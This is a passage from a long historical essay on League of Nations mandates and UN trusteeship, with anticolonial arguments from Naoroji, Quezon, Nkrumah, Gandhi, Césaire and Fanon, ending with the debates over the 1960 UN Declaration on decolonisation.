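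The victorious powers, not the League, chose the mandatories. On 7 May 1919, eight months before the League came into existence, Wilson, Lloyd George and the French and Italian premiers met at Versailles to allot the German colonies. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of a Meeting Held in the Conference Room* (1919) lists only these men, a few of their ministers, secretaries and an interpreter as present.

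For the Ottoman territories, Article 22 made the inhabitants' wishes "a principal consideration" in choosing the mandatory power. An American commission toured Syria in the summer of 1919 and found strong opposition to France. A Syrian congress in Damascus asked for independence. The Allies gave Syria to France anyway, at San Remo in April 1920, and in July a French army took Damascus. The mandatories also drafted the terms of their own mandates, as the Office of the Historian notes, though the League's Council reviewed the drafts and had some revised.

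### Reports, questions and petitions

The Permanent Mandates Commission, which first met in October 1921, initially had nine members, most of them from states that held no mandate. They sat as individuals, not as delegates, though many were former colonial governors or diplomats. Each year a mandatory submitted a printed report on subjects such as land, labour, schools and public order. It then sent a representative to Geneva, sometimes the governor himself, and the members questioned him for hours or days. The League published the minutes. The Commission wrote its observations for the Council, which could pass recommendations on to the mandatory.

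The members could ask sharp questions, but they had to rely mainly on what the mandatory had told them. Forji Amin points out that neither the Covenant nor the mandates provided for inspection visits. Because the Council acted by unanimity, a mandatory could also block action against itself. The League had no sanction for a broken trust, and it lacked the powers to inspect and revoke that Woolf had proposed.

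Inhabitants could petition the League under rules that the Council adopted in 1923. They had to submit the petition to the government they were complaining about, which forwarded it with its own comments. The Commission would not consider complaints that conflicted with the terms of the mandate, so inhabitants could complain that a mandatory was governing badly but could not ask for it to leave. People who valued self-government in itself, and not only as a means to good government, therefore had no admissible complaint. In 1926 the Commission asked whether it might sometimes hear petitioners in person. The mandatories objected, and the Council refused.

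The mandates allowed members of the League to take a mandatory power to the Permanent Court of International Justice. In 1924 Greece used this right to sue Britain on behalf of a Greek businessman, Mavrommatis, over his concessions in Palestine. The inhabitants of Palestine could not bring cases to the Court themselves.

### Two peoples who protested

The Bondelswarts were Nama herders in the south of South West Africa who hunted with dogs. The South African administration imposed a heavy dog tax, partly because white farmers wanted labour, and many Bondelswarts could not pay. In May 1922, when Smuts was South Africa's prime minister, the administrator, Gysbert Hofmeyr, marched against the Bondelswarts with about 400 men after they refused to hand over several wanted men. He also had two aeroplanes bomb their camp. More than a hundred people died, including women and children.

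Dantès Bellegarde, the delegate of Haiti, raised the killings in the League Assembly that September. The Commission took up the case in 1923 but had to rely on conflicting South African accounts. It criticised the tax and the treatment of the Bondelswarts but could not agree on whether the force had been excessive. The Council hoped for better news in later reports, and Hofmeyr kept his post. The mandate did nothing for the Bondelswarts, but it gave a small black republic the right to question a white government about a massacre. No one outside the British Empire would have had that right over a similar event in Kenya.

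In Western Samoa the Mau, an organised and largely peaceful movement for Samoan self-government, began in 1926 and soon had the support of most Samoans. New Zealand deported some of the movement's leaders. In 1928 the Commission considered a petition with nearly 8,000 signatures, from a population of about 40,000. Olaf Nelson, a Samoan-Swedish merchant and one of the deported leaders, travelled to Geneva but could not get a hearing. The Commission mostly sided with New Zealand and blamed Nelson for the trouble. On 28 December 1929 New Zealand police fired on a Mau procession in Apia and killed at least eight people, among them the high chief Tupua Tamasese Lealofi.

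Signatures from a large share of the adult men are good evidence of what a people wants, and Wilson had said that the ward must have a means of expressing itself. But the Commission saw its job as judging the quality of the administration, and it treated a people's wish to govern itself chiefly as a problem of public order.

The Commission did better on legal status. In a 1926 treaty with Portugal, South Africa described itself as possessing sovereignty over South West Africa. The Commission asked year after year what that meant, until South Africa accepted the League's position in 1930. This stopped South Africa from annexing the territory by stealth. Here the Commission only needed a government to change its wording, and it had the means to press for that.

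### Iraq's release, 1932

In January 1919 Lloyd George thought that a century might pass before the peoples he put in his first class, such as the Arabs, were properly organised, but Iraq left its mandate after twelve years. It was the only one of fourteen mandated territories to become independent under the League, as the Wilson Center notes in *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*.

Britain had wanted a cheaper way to control Iraq ever since a large revolt in 1920. In 1921 it made Faisal, an Arab prince whom the French had driven out of Damascus, king. It then governed mainly through treaties with him, while British advisers sat in the ministries. In November 1929 Britain told the League that it would propose Iraq for membership in 1932. Before doing so, it settled its own terms in a treaty of June 1930, which was to run for twenty-five years from independence. Britain kept two air bases and the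 right to move troops through Iraq, and the two states would consult on foreign policy. The main oil concession already belonged to a mostly foreign-owned company in which Britain had a large interest.

The League had never said how a mandate ends. The Council asked the Commission for general conditions, and in 1931 it approved a list of five. The territory must have:

1. a settled government that can keep essential services running;
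2. the ability to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence;
3. the ability to keep the peace throughout its territory;
4. enough revenue for the normal needs of government;
5. laws and courts that give equal and regular justice to all.

The new state also had to guarantee rights, including those of racial, religious and linguistic minorities, of foreigners and missionaries, and of anyone who had legally acquired property or concessions under the mandate. These conditions are much more definite than anything in Mill. They require a state that can function and honour its contracts, but they don't require elections, a parliament or the consent of the governed. Britain itself needed allies to meet the second condition in both world wars. A colony under a competent governor could have met most of them.

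The Commission had doubts, especially about minorities. Kurds and Assyrians had petitioned for protection or autonomy. The Assyrians were Christians, many of them refugees from the mountains of south-eastern Turkey. Britain had recruited them into a separate force, the Levies, which guarded its air bases and had fought Kurdish and other rebels. Sir Francis Humphrys, the British high commissioner, assured the Commission that Iraqis were tolerant, and said that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy. The Commission had no way to check his assurance, and wrote that without his declaration it could not have contemplated ending the mandate. The Assembly admitted Iraq unanimously on 3 October 1932.

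Ten months later, after a clash on the Syrian border between the army and several hundred armed Assyrians, Iraqi troops and tribesmen killed Assyrian civilians in villages across the north. At Simele, on 11 August 1933, soldiers shot about 300 people, most of them unarmed men. Estimates of the total killed range from 600 to several thousand. Britain still had aircraft in the country but did not use them to protect the Assyrians or press for an international inquiry. Iraq had accepted the League's right to watch over its minorities, but the League could only express regret and look for another home for the Assyrians. Plans to settle them in Brazil and British Guiana failed, and several thousand Assyrians settled in French-run Syria.

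Iraq plainly failed the condition about minorities, so a defender of trusteeship could say that it left the mandate too soon. But it is much less clear that more years of British rule would have helped, because Britain had used the Assyrians as soldiers and so made them many enemies. The League also applied the test of readiness for self-government only to the peoples under mandate. South African forces had killed civilians in South West Africa, and nobody at Geneva took this as evidence that South Africans were unready to govern themselves.

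The release followed Britain's timetable. The Wilson Center argues that by reaching terms with nationalist politicians, Britain kept its military rights and concessions and escaped irritating scrutiny. Susan Pedersen's history of the mandates, *The Guardians* (2015), has a chapter on the subject titled "An independence safe for empire".

### Publicity and hierarchy

Pedersen thinks the main effect of the mandates came from publicity. The League did not govern the territories, but it made the governments that did explain themselves in public, and their critics could use the explanations. According to *The Guardians*, a review in Times Higher Education, she argues that oversight made imperial rule "more burdensome" and helped to spread the idea that every territory should be a state. Officials who had to defend direct rule every year began to wonder whether a friendly client state would be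 less trouble. Timothy Shenk, introducing an interview with her in *Booked*, writes that the League's technocrats helped to destroy the imperial order they had set out to protect. *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face*, a review in The Nation, finds both hypocrisy and genuine idealism in her account.

In *Globalization and its Discontents* (2016), the legal scholar Antony Anghie treats the mandates as a radical project to create sovereign states out of colonial territories. Unlike European states, which had not had to qualify for sovereignty, the new states would receive it from outside after experts had reshaped their laws and economies. In his 2005 book, as quoted by Forji Amin, Anghie says the mandate system "universalized the civilizing mission as a legal doctrine". On this view, the mandates kept the old ranking of civilised and backward peoples and made it a permanent part of international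 law.

Forji Amin calls the mandates colonies in everything but name. Britain ran its part of the Cameroons together with Nigeria and its part of Togoland together with the Gold Coast, and it put Tanganyika in a customs union with Kenya and Uganda. But he acknowledges that the threat of embarrassment sometimes restrained the worst abuses.

Pedersen's and Anghie's accounts are mostly compatible, and Iraq supports both, since scrutiny encouraged Britain to leave and outsiders designed the kind of independence Iraq got. Pedersen's claim about the fall of empire is harder to test. The Gold Coast, an ordinary colony that no League commission examined, became independent as Ghana in 1957, four years before Tanganyika. Supervision did not free the supervised territories first, so if it sped up the end of empire, it must have done so mainly by changing what people everywhere thought a colonial power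 had to justify.

### Trusteeship under the United Nations

On 18 April 1946, the League's last Assembly paid tribute to the Commission in its *Resolution on Mandates*. The Assembly recalled Iraq's progress to "complete independence" and welcomed the independence of Syria, Lebanon and Transjordan. The resolution does not mention the Assyrians, or Palestine, where Britain was losing control. The Assembly also noted that the new United Nations Charter contained principles corresponding to Article 22.

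The Charter went further in two ways. Article 73 covers every territory whose people do not yet fully govern themselves, including ordinary colonies, roughly the extension Woolf had wanted. Governments that hold such territories accept a "sacred trust" to put the inhabitants' interests first, develop self-government and take account of political aspirations. But the article promises self-government, not independence, and creates no commission to question the governments. The colonial powers had to send the Secretary-General only technical information on economic, social and educational conditions, and political reports were voluntary.

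Article 76 of the Charter sets the aims of a smaller system, for trust territories. The administering state was to promote progress towards "self-government or independence", according to the territory's circumstances and "the freely expressed wishes of the peoples concerned". Article 22 had avoided that wording. Article 76 lists international peace and security first, ahead of the inhabitants' advancement.

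Ten of the eleven trust territories were former mandates, and the eleventh was Italian Somaliland. No colonial power ever put one of its other colonies under trusteeship, though the Charter invited them to. South Africa refused to hand over South West Africa, which led to a long series of cases at the World Court.

The Trusteeship Council, which began work in 1947, had several powers that the Mandates Commission had lacked. It sent visiting missions to the territories, usually every three years. Petitioners could write directly to the United Nations, and some spoke to the Council in person. Julius Nyerere, the leader of Tanganyika's main nationalist party, did so in 1955. A visiting mission had just suggested that Tanganyika could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years, and Britain had objected to any timetable. The country became independent in 1961 with Nyerere as prime minister.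 The Council's members were governments, not individual experts, and the Charter divided the seats equally between states that administered trust territories and states that did not. Members such as the Soviet Union and India could therefore regularly argue that the trustees should leave.

The United Nations fixed the end of the trust in advance in one case. In 1949 the General Assembly decided that Somaliland would become independent after ten years under Italian administration, and the territory became independent on 1 July 1960. International trusteeship came closest here to the fixed age of majority in a family trust, because nobody had to certify that the Somalis were ready.

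Elsewhere the United Nations organised votes. British Togoland chose in 1956 to join the Gold Coast. In 1961 the two parts of the British Cameroons could choose to join either Nigeria or Cameroon, but the ballot did not offer separate independence, so voters were free to choose only between options that others had set. Western Samoa voted for independence in the same year and became independent on 1 January 1962, thirty-three years after the Commission heard and dismissed the Mau's petition.

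The last trust territory was a group of western Pacific islands that the United States had taken from Japan. The United States had insisted on a special "strategic" status, which put the islands under the Security Council, where it had a veto, and let it close areas to inspection. Most of the islands settled their political status in the 1980s, but Palau's constitution banned nuclear weapons unless three-quarters of voters agreed to admit them. The agreement that the United States wanted repeatedly failed to reach that threshold. In 1992 Palauans changed the rule to a simple majority, and in 1993 they approved the agreement, which gives the United States control over defence and the right to exclude other countries' forces. Palau became independent on 1 October 1994, and the Trusteeship Council suspended its work a month later.

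## The anticolonial case for self-government before good government

People under mandate who petitioned the League could complain about the quality of their government but could not ask for its removal. Politicians and writers outside that procedure attacked the whole case for trusteeship. They had five main arguments: that the trustee serves its own interests, that tutelage does not teach people to govern themselves, that whoever judges a people's readiness for self-rule benefits from finding them unready, that living as a ward is an injury whatever the benefits, and that self-rule is worth having even with its mistakes. Most speakers mixed these arguments, though each requires different evidence.

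### The drain of wealth from India

Dadabhai Naoroji, a mathematics teacher from Bombay who moved to London in 1855 and later sat in the House of Commons, used figures to support the charge that British rule was self-interested. Year after year, India exported more than it imported. A country with such a surplus normally receives the difference in gold or in claims on foreigners. India used much of it to pay for British rule: salaries and pensions that officials spent at home, the costs of the India Office in London, and interest on loans, some of them for wars. Naoroji called this the drain. According to The 1991 Project (2024), a research project on the Indian economy, he believed that it took as much as a quarter of India's tax revenue. In *Poverty of India*, a set of papers he read in Bombay in 1876, Naoroji put India's annual output at about 20 rupees a head. He concluded that even in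 a good season this would hardly buy the food and clothing that the government gave to convicts.

Dadabhai Naoroji blamed India's poverty on the staffing of its government. As Patel explains in *Dadabhai Naoroji believed the Indian civil service was the reason for India’s poverty*, Naoroji tied the size of the drain of wealth from India to the number of Britons in the administration. An Indian official would have spent his pay and pension in India.

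This is an argument against the benefit premise, especially the claim that the trustee governs for the people's good. Officials answered that India's money was buying railways, defence and peace. Some of it was, but Indians had no say in what it bought or at what price. A family trustee who hired his own relatives at the estate's expense would soon have had to justify it in court.

Naoroji did not at first conclude that the British should leave. In an 1871 speech, *The Benefits of British Rule*, he credited them with education, order and a free press, but reported that Indians called the system "the knife of sugar", smooth and sweet and still a knife. He had no doubt that the British would do justice once they knew what Indians wanted. In the title of his 1901 book, *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India*, he was still judging British rule by Britain's own standards. His remedy was to give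 Indians government posts, which Britain could have done as a reformed trustee. By 1906, when he presided over the Indian National Congress at eighty-one, he was asking for self-government "like that of the United Kingdom or the Colonies", and he quoted Campbell-Bannerman's sentence from Stirling in support.

Later writers put the charge more harshly. In *I Speak of Freedom*, Nkrumah (1961) called the mission to civilise Africa a cloak under which Europeans had robbed the continent.

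### Learning by practice

Naoroji noticed a second loss, which he called moral poverty. British officials spent their careers learning how to run Indian districts and then took that knowledge home. Candidates for the senior civil service had to sit the examination in London, and from 1878 they could be no older than nineteen, so very few Indians got in. A government that meant to train Indians to succeed it would have appointed them to these posts so they could learn the work.

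This attacks the tutelage premise, and there is a more general form of the attack, which does not depend on who got the jobs. People learn to govern by governing, so a ruler who keeps the decisions also keeps the lessons. In 1825 the English historian Thomas Babington Macaulay mocked politicians who thought that no people should be free until it was fit to use its freedom. He compared them to the fool who would not go into the water until he had learned to swim. (Eight years later he told the Commons that India could not have representative institutions.)

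Manuel Quezon, the leading politician of the Philippines, applied the point to his own country, which the United States had taken from Spain in 1898. He told the *Chicago Daily News* in 1925 that America had helped Filipinos learn much of the art of government, but that they could master it "only by self-practice", as people master medicine or music. *Remembering Quezon* (2007), by his grandson under the name mlq3, reprints the interview.

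A careful trustee can accept most of this and transfer power in stages, as Woolf proposed, with local councils and ministries providing the practice. But while the trustee can still step in, nobody else gets the experience of bearing final responsibility for decisions, which the last stage of the training is supposed to give. Mill had made much the same objection to the good despot.

### A judge with a stake in the answer

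A colonial power decided for itself when its ward was ready for self-government, and it stood to lose bases, markets and posts by granting it. In *Gold Coast Revolution* (1953), the Trinidadian writer George Padmore observed that no British colonial secretary of any party had ever set a time limit for a colony's independence. He wrote that the pace depended on how much pressure the colony's people applied.

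The Philippines offers an unusually clear test because American governments of both parties judged its readiness for independence within a few months of each other. In 1916 the US Congress promised independence once the islands had a stable government. In December 1920 President Wilson, a Democrat, reported that Filipinos had met the condition. The Republicans took office in March 1921 and sent General Leonard Wood and a former governor, Cameron Forbes, to reassess, and they advised against independence. Wood stayed on as governor-general. According to The Spectator (1925), he telegraphed Washington that he sympathised with the Filipinos' wish for independence but knew they were not yet prepared, and the magazine thought he sounded like a British official in India. The Atlantic's *The Philippines* says that American policy there was party policy and changed radically when power changed hands.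 Congress set a timetable for independence in 1934, with support from American farmers who wanted to keep out Philippine sugar and coconut oil.

Wood did have some evidence, since the government-owned Philippine National Bank, which opened in 1916, had lost most of its capital on bad loans. But it is unlikely that Filipinos' ability to govern themselves fell in 1921 and then recovered by the time independence suited the sugar growers.

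Kwame Nkrumah, who led the elected government of the Gold Coast, made the general case for self-government to its assembly on 10 July 1953, when he introduced a motion asking Britain for independence. "For who but a people themselves can say when they are prepared?" he asked in the speech, *Today we are here to claim this right to our independence* (1953). His only criterion was a people's readiness to take on the responsibilities of ruling themselves.

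The argument challenges the accountability premise, and therefore the authority of any finding that a people is not ready for self-government. The finding could still be true, since a judge with a stake in the outcome may be right. Nationalist leaders also had a stake, because they would take office under self-government. Britain asked for one more election in the Gold Coast before it would set a date for independence, and in July 1956 Nkrumah's party won 71 of the 104 seats with about 57 per cent of the vote.

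### The injury of being a ward

In *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950), Aimé Césaire, a poet who represented Martinique in the French National Assembly, answered lists of roads built and diseases cured by pointing to the people whom colonial rule had taught to feel inferior, to kneel and to despair. He summed up colonisation as "thingification" and wrote that it turned the colonised person into an instrument and the coloniser into a drill sergeant or a prison guard. He did not reject the benefits themselves, and said that Africans and Asians were asking for schools and ports that Europe was refusing them.

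Césaire later raised the same objection against his own allies. In 1956 he left the French Communist Party with an open letter to its leader, Maurice Thorez. The party opposed imperialism, but Césaire complained that it behaved like a big brother who takes a younger one by the hand to lead him to Reason and Progress. He wanted colonised peoples to have the right to take the initiative. Since the party was not taking anyone's wealth, the letter separates the harm of guardianship from that of exploitation more clearly than the *Discourse* does.

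Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist who also came from Martinique, gave a small example in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952). French doctors may well have given black patients the right medicine, but they often spoke to them in pidgin, as an adult might use baby talk to a child. The doctors said they meant no offence. Fanon replied that this lack of intent was what made the patient angry, because the doctor had classified him without a thought.

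Césaire and Fanon attack the moral principle that one people may treat another as its ward. This principle connects the premises about capacity and benefit to a right to rule, and they do not dispute the premises themselves. But both men described colonial rule full of racial contempt, so their examples do not settle whether foreign rule without that contempt would cause the same injury.

### "Self-government with danger"

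When Nkrumah started a newspaper in Accra in 1948, he gave it the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". *Nkrumah of Ghana speaks* (Kenworthy, 1959), a booklet of quotations, prints the sentence with his reasons. He argued that Ghanaians would make mistakes, as every nation had, but the mistakes would be theirs to put right. A people under foreign rule, he said, blames its rulers for whatever goes wrong, and its "sense of responsibility will remain dulled". *The Political and Social Thought of Kwame Nkrumah* (Biney, 2011) records that in the United States in 1951 he claimed for his people "the right to govern or misgovern themselves".

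Quezon's version is more famous, and its origin is harder to establish. He said that he would rather have a government "run like hell by Filipinos" than one "run like heaven by Americans". According to mlq3, Alfredo Saulo's 1978 reference book on Quezon dates the remark to about 1922, relying partly on Teodoro Kalaw's autobiography. In the 1925 interview, Quezon said more mildly that he preferred a country "ill-governed by the Filipinos" to one that Americans governed well. The wording people usually quote comes from *Speech of President Quezon on Civil Liberties, December 9, 1939*, in which Quezon quoted himself to students.

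The version that Saulo dates to 1922 includes a reason, which The Long View's *That most famous phrase* (2025) also prints, that "no matter how bad, a Filipino government might be improved." This makes the remark less defiant than it sounds, because Quezon was claiming that people can correct a bad government of their own but cannot stop a good foreign one from getting worse. He had just seen this happen. In the 1939 speech he explained that he first made the remark because Wood was undoing the work of the previous governor-general, Francis Burton Harrison, who had let Filipinos run much of the government. He also drew laughter from the students by denying that Filipino government was hell or that any foreign government could be heaven.

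Nkrumah claimed a right to misgovern without promising any such improvement, so his claim is closer to the intrinsic reading of the slogan. But he also told the assembly in 1953 that self-government was "not an end in itself" but a means to a good life for everyone. The two statements are compatible if the right does not depend on the results and the hope of better results is a reason to use it. On this view, a people may refuse a trustee even if the capacity and benefit premises are both true.

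### Gandhi's Hind Swaraj

Gandhi thought most Indian nationalists were asking for the wrong thing. He wrote *Hind Swaraj* in Gujarati in ten days in November 1909, on a ship from England to South Africa, and published his own English translation, *Indian Home Rule*, in March 1910. In it, an impatient Reader questions an Editor, who gives Gandhi's views. Rothermund's *Gandhi’s Hind Swaraj as a Political Manifesto* traces the dialogue to Gandhi's conversations in London with a friend, Pranjivan Mehta, when some young Indians were turning to terrorism.

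The Reader wants India to have its own army, navy and splendour, as Japan did. In the chapter *What is Swaraj*, the Editor answers that this is "English rule without the Englishman". He says the Reader wants "the tiger's nature, but not the tiger", which would turn India into Englistan. UCLA's *Hind Swaraj* explains that Gandhi thought brown rulers would make little difference to the people if they governed by the same principles as the white ones. He pointed to Italy, where he thought labourers were no better off after the country threw off the Austrians.

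"Swaraj" means self-rule, and Gandhi used it for a person's rule over himself as well as a nation's. He held that Indians would have swaraj when they learned to govern themselves in this inner sense, which each of them had to achieve personally. Like the capacity premise, this makes freedom depend on a kind of fitness, but one that no trustee can teach or certify. Gandhi did not think the English had it either, and he was scathing about their Parliament.

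The book also conflicts with Gandhi's bluntest later statement, that every nation is fit to manage its affairs, however badly. In 1909 the Editor says he would bow to the English if they could secure the welfare of the whole people, and that he does not want Indian princes to crush their subjects once the English have gone. At that time Gandhi cared more about the people's welfare than about the nationality of their rulers. He seems to have changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, by 1920, when he took up the slogan against British rule.

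Gandhi's account of British power had more influence than his attack on modern civilisation. He wrote that Indians had given India to the English rather than having it taken from them. In his account, Indians had bought the Company's goods, wanted its silver and asked for its help in their quarrels, and they still kept the British there by working for them. Leo Tolstoy had made much the same argument in *A Letter to a Hindu*, which Gandhi translated on the same voyage. The numbers support this view. About a thousand senior civil servants and some 75,000 British soldiers held a country of roughly 300 million people, and Indians made up most of the army and nearly all of the police and the clerks.

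If Gandhi was right, Indians did not have to be judged ready for self-government, because they could end the trust by refusing to work for it. He denied that their cooperation amounted to consent, as a defender of empire might claim. He said they had cooperated out of greed and fear, and had a duty to stop. In 1920 he promised swaraj within a year if Indians gave up British titles, courts, schools and cloth. Many did so, but most soldiers and policemen stayed at their posts. He called off the campaign in February 1922 after a crowd at Chauri Chaura killed twenty-two policemen. British rule did depend on Indian cooperation, but ending it required far more people to act together, and to take far greater risks, than the book suggests.

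Biney describes Nkrumah's Positive Action campaign of January 1950, which used strikes and boycotts on Gandhi's model. The British imprisoned him for it. He stood for election from his cell in February 1951 and won 22,780 of the 23,122 votes. The governor, Sir Charles Arden-Clarke, released him and the next day invited him to lead the colony's government business, since he could hardly make the new constitution work without the party that had won.

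### Gradualists and radicals

Gold Coast nationalists disagreed about how long to wait for self-government. The United Gold Coast Convention, a party of lawyers, merchants and other professionals, demanded it "in the shortest time possible". The party hired Nkrumah as its organiser in 1947. He broke away in 1949 to found the Convention People's Party, whose slogan was "Self-Government NOW".

Biney finds that the slogans reflected a difference of class. The Convention's leaders expected to replace the British themselves, and some called Nkrumah's followers a rabble. One of its founders, the lawyer J. B. Danquah, told the American novelist Richard Wright that he did not like "this thing of the masses". These men rejected the capacity premise when the British applied it to Africans, but believed something similar about Africans with less schooling than themselves.

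Nkrumah did not get self-government at once. His ministers shared power with British officials for six years after the 1951 election, an arrangement he described in his autobiography as an apprenticeship under official control. He called the 1951 constitution "bogus and fraudulent" but worked under it because he saw it as a stepping stone to self-government.

Danquah used several of the arguments at different times. *Akufo Addo said they forgive Kwame Nkrumah for JB Danquah’s death* (Akufo-Addo, 2015), a memorial speech by a politician who claims Danquah's legacy, quotes many of them. In 1947 Danquah objected that the people in charge were "not under the control of those who are governed". In 1950 he attacked the colonial government as extravagant and out of touch, and said the country would go on agitating until it had a better one. In 1952 he called freedom a birthright, not a diploma to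 earn after years of study. The 1950 complaint is the weakest ground for independence, because Britain could have met it by sending a thriftier governor, although the 1947 objection would still have applied.

Césaire sought equality within France for Martinique rather than independence. In 1946 he steered a law through the French parliament that made the island a department of France, with the same legal status as those on the mainland. He thought at the time that equal citizenship would end its subordination. Quezon's enthusiasm for independence from the United States varied over time. *The Political philosophy of Manuel L. Quezon*, a Filipino critique from 1966, says that he was pro-American under Wilson and Roosevelt and anti-American under the Republicans in between.

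### Self-determination as freedom from domination

Danquah's complaint of 1947 resembles the idea that Getachew (2019), in *Worldmaking after Empire*, finds at the centre of anticolonial thought. She studies seven English-speaking thinkers of the Black Atlantic, including Nkrumah, Padmore, W. E. B. Du Bois and Julius Nyerere. On her reading, they understood self-determination as non-domination, or freedom from another's unchecked power, even when that power is used kindly. AAIHS's *The Impossibility of Black Sovereignty* connects this to the republican theory of liberty that Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner revived. In this theory, a slave with a gentle master is unfree because the master could stop being gentle at any time. Tom Kettle had used the same comparison in the 1910 debate on votes for women.

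Getachew thinks that most histories, which treat decolonisation as the replacement of foreign rulers by nation-states, leave out half of what anticolonial thinkers wanted. These thinkers saw empire as a worldwide system that had drawn colonies into trade and law on unequal terms and ranked peoples by race. A new state could have its own flag and parliament and still depend on foreign buyers, lenders and armies. In a summary of her book published by the British International Studies Association, Getachew points to Ethiopia and Liberia, which were formally sovereign and still suffered domination. Independence therefore had to come with international changes, and the thinkers she studies pursued three: a legal right to self-determination at the United Nations, regional federations in Africa and the Caribbean, and a New International Economic Order that would redistribute wealth between states.

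This interpretation explains why Nkrumah said on the night of Ghana's independence, in March 1957, that independence was "meaningless" without the liberation of the whole continent. It also makes the five arguments parts of one complaint, that a ruler whom the governed cannot check may enrich himself, keep decisions to himself, prolong the trusteeship and treat adults as children. The interpretation fits Gandhi less well, since much of what he wanted was control over oneself. "Non-domination" is also a later scholar's word, and the anticolonial writers more often spoke of slavery.

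Non-domination is a demanding standard because it applies to domestic rule as well as foreign rule. A president who can imprison his critics at will dominates them just as a colonial governor could. Getachew says that self-determination also included a democratic politics of citizenship at home.

### Independence under a despot

Defenders of empire had long warned that colonised peoples would only exchange a foreign master for a worse one of their own, and they could soon cite Ghana as evidence. About six months after independence, Time reported that freedom and justice, the words on the new Independence Arch in Accra, seemed to be in retreat. Nkrumah's government was then trying to deport two of his opponents. In 1958 it took the power to detain people for up to five years without trial. Danquah, who had fought for independence alongside Nkrumah, died in prison in February 1965 while detained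 under that power. One earlier sign was a letter that Nkrumah wrote from a British prison in 1950, which Biney quotes, in which he wanted his party's candidates to "swear allegiance to Kwame Nkrumah".

One reply was that colonial government was also despotic, and left its powers to the governments that followed. When students complained in 1939 that the Philippine constitution let the president suspend habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a court review his detention, Quezon answered that the drafters had copied the clause from an American law. American governors had held the same power without any protest from the students. He then asked the students whether they would trust a man of their own flesh and blood less than a foreigner, and called it almost treason to argue that Filipinos would be freer under the Americans. Quezon was right about the source of the clause, but the power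 was no safer in Filipino hands, and Ferdinand Marcos used the same part of the constitution to declare martial law in 1972.

Quezon also replied that a people can improve a bad government if it is their own. Filipinos did drive Marcos out in 1986, though only after fourteen years. But this argument holds only where people keep some means of changing their rulers, so it supports elections and a free press as much as independence. Danquah had made this point in 1948, when he asked for a constitution that would let Ghanaians "let off steam" in regular elections.

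Gandhi would not have counted a home-grown tyranny as swaraj, because it would have kept the oppressive nature of British rule without the British. He recommended that Indians stop obeying unjust laws, whether the British or other Indians made them.

Fanon gave the most detailed answer in *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961), which he finished when most of the new African states were a year or two old. He predicted that a small middle class would take over the settlers' jobs and houses, act as an agent for foreign business and hide behind a popular leader and a single party. He blamed this partly on colonial rule, which had produced a middle class with no industry of its own, and partly on nationalist parties, which had stopped involving the people in politics after independence. His remedy was to involve ordinary people in decisions, even if this caused delays. He wrote that if building a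 bridge did not add to the understanding of the people who worked on it, they should go on swimming across the river.

Fanon, who wanted the Europeans gone, made a good prediction. But his remedy depends on leaders who have reasons not to adopt it. Chiu and Taylor found the same difficulty in Mill's self-extinguishing despot. The anticolonial replies are weakest where a people's own ruler is worse than the foreigner he replaced and no one can remove him. Such a people cannot improve its government as Quezon promised it could, and it is hardly using Nkrumah's right to misgovern itself, since one man holds the power.

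## The 1960 declaration: unpreparedness is no ground for delay

In 1960 the opponents of empire gained enough votes at the United Nations to change its official doctrine. Seventeen newly independent states joined that autumn, sixteen of them African. On 14 December the General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, adopted Resolution 1514, the *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960). Under its third paragraph, inadequate "political, economic, social or educational preparedness" should "never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

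### The Soviet proposal and the Afro-Asian draft

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, raised the subject in a speech to the Assembly on 23 September. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1514*, a chapter from the UN's yearbook, lists the three demands in his draft declaration: immediate independence for every colony and trust territory, an end to colonial possessions and leased areas in other countries, and respect by all states for one another's sovereignty and territory. The British delegate answered that the world's "three newest colonies" were Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union had annexed.

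Many African and Asian governments shared Khrushchev's aim but did not want colonialism to become a Cold War dispute. On 28 November Cambodia introduced a separate draft on behalf of twenty-six of them, and forty-three eventually sponsored it. The Indonesian delegate, who had worked on the text, said it took about four weeks to find a compromise between views that were very far apart.

The Soviet delegation then tried to add a deadline, the end of 1961, and a promise to return to the subject at the next session. India's delegate said his country would be glad to see colonialism end by that date, but he abstained on the deadline. He thought a declaration of principles should be usable at any time. He also disliked the Soviet call for negotiations, because a colonial power could use them to introduce conditions. The UN General Assembly's *947th Plenary Meeting* (1960) records the votes:

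| Text | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet declaration: the three demands | 32 | 35 | 30 |
| Soviet declaration: the rest | 25 | 43 | 29 |
| Soviet amendment: independence for all by the end of 1961 | 29 | 47 | 22 |
| Soviet amendment: discuss implementation in 1961 | 41 | 35 | 22 |
| Afro-Asian declaration | 89 | 0 | 9 |

The second amendment won a majority but not the two-thirds it needed. The Assembly had set a deadline for Somaliland's independence, but it rejected the proposal to set one of 1961 for all colonies.

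### Nine abstentions

The abstainers were Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the British, American and Portuguese delegates explained their votes that afternoon.

David Ormsby-Gore, for Britain, said he shared the sponsors' aims but disagreed with their wording. The declaration's first paragraph condemns "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation", and he assumed it could not apply to British territories, because Britain governed them in accordance with the UN Charter. He thought the second paragraph, which gives all peoples a right of self-determination, was out of place while the Assembly was still trying to define that right elsewhere. He also wanted the declaration to put more weight on the duties of governments that still held colonies.

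James Wadsworth, for the United States, complained that the declaration gave the colonial powers no credit for what they had done. He also thought it treated full independence as the only acceptable goal, when self-government within a larger state might sometimes be better. His delegation had wanted to vote in favour, but President Eisenhower told it to abstain after an appeal from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan.

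Portugal's delegate objected that the text ignored practical complications and the "new type of colonialism" in the communist world. Two weeks earlier, in the UN General Assembly's *928th Plenary Meeting* (1960), he had denied that Portugal had colonies at all. He said Angola and Mozambique were parts of a single state and had equal status in law. The Ethiopian delegate asked him to imagine an African country passing a law that made a European country its province. Such a law would have no effect, he said, and Portugal's did only because Portugal had the soldiers to enforce it. Yugoslavia's delegate added that Portuguese law classed some ten million Africans in the two territories as "uncivilized" and denied them the rights of citizens.

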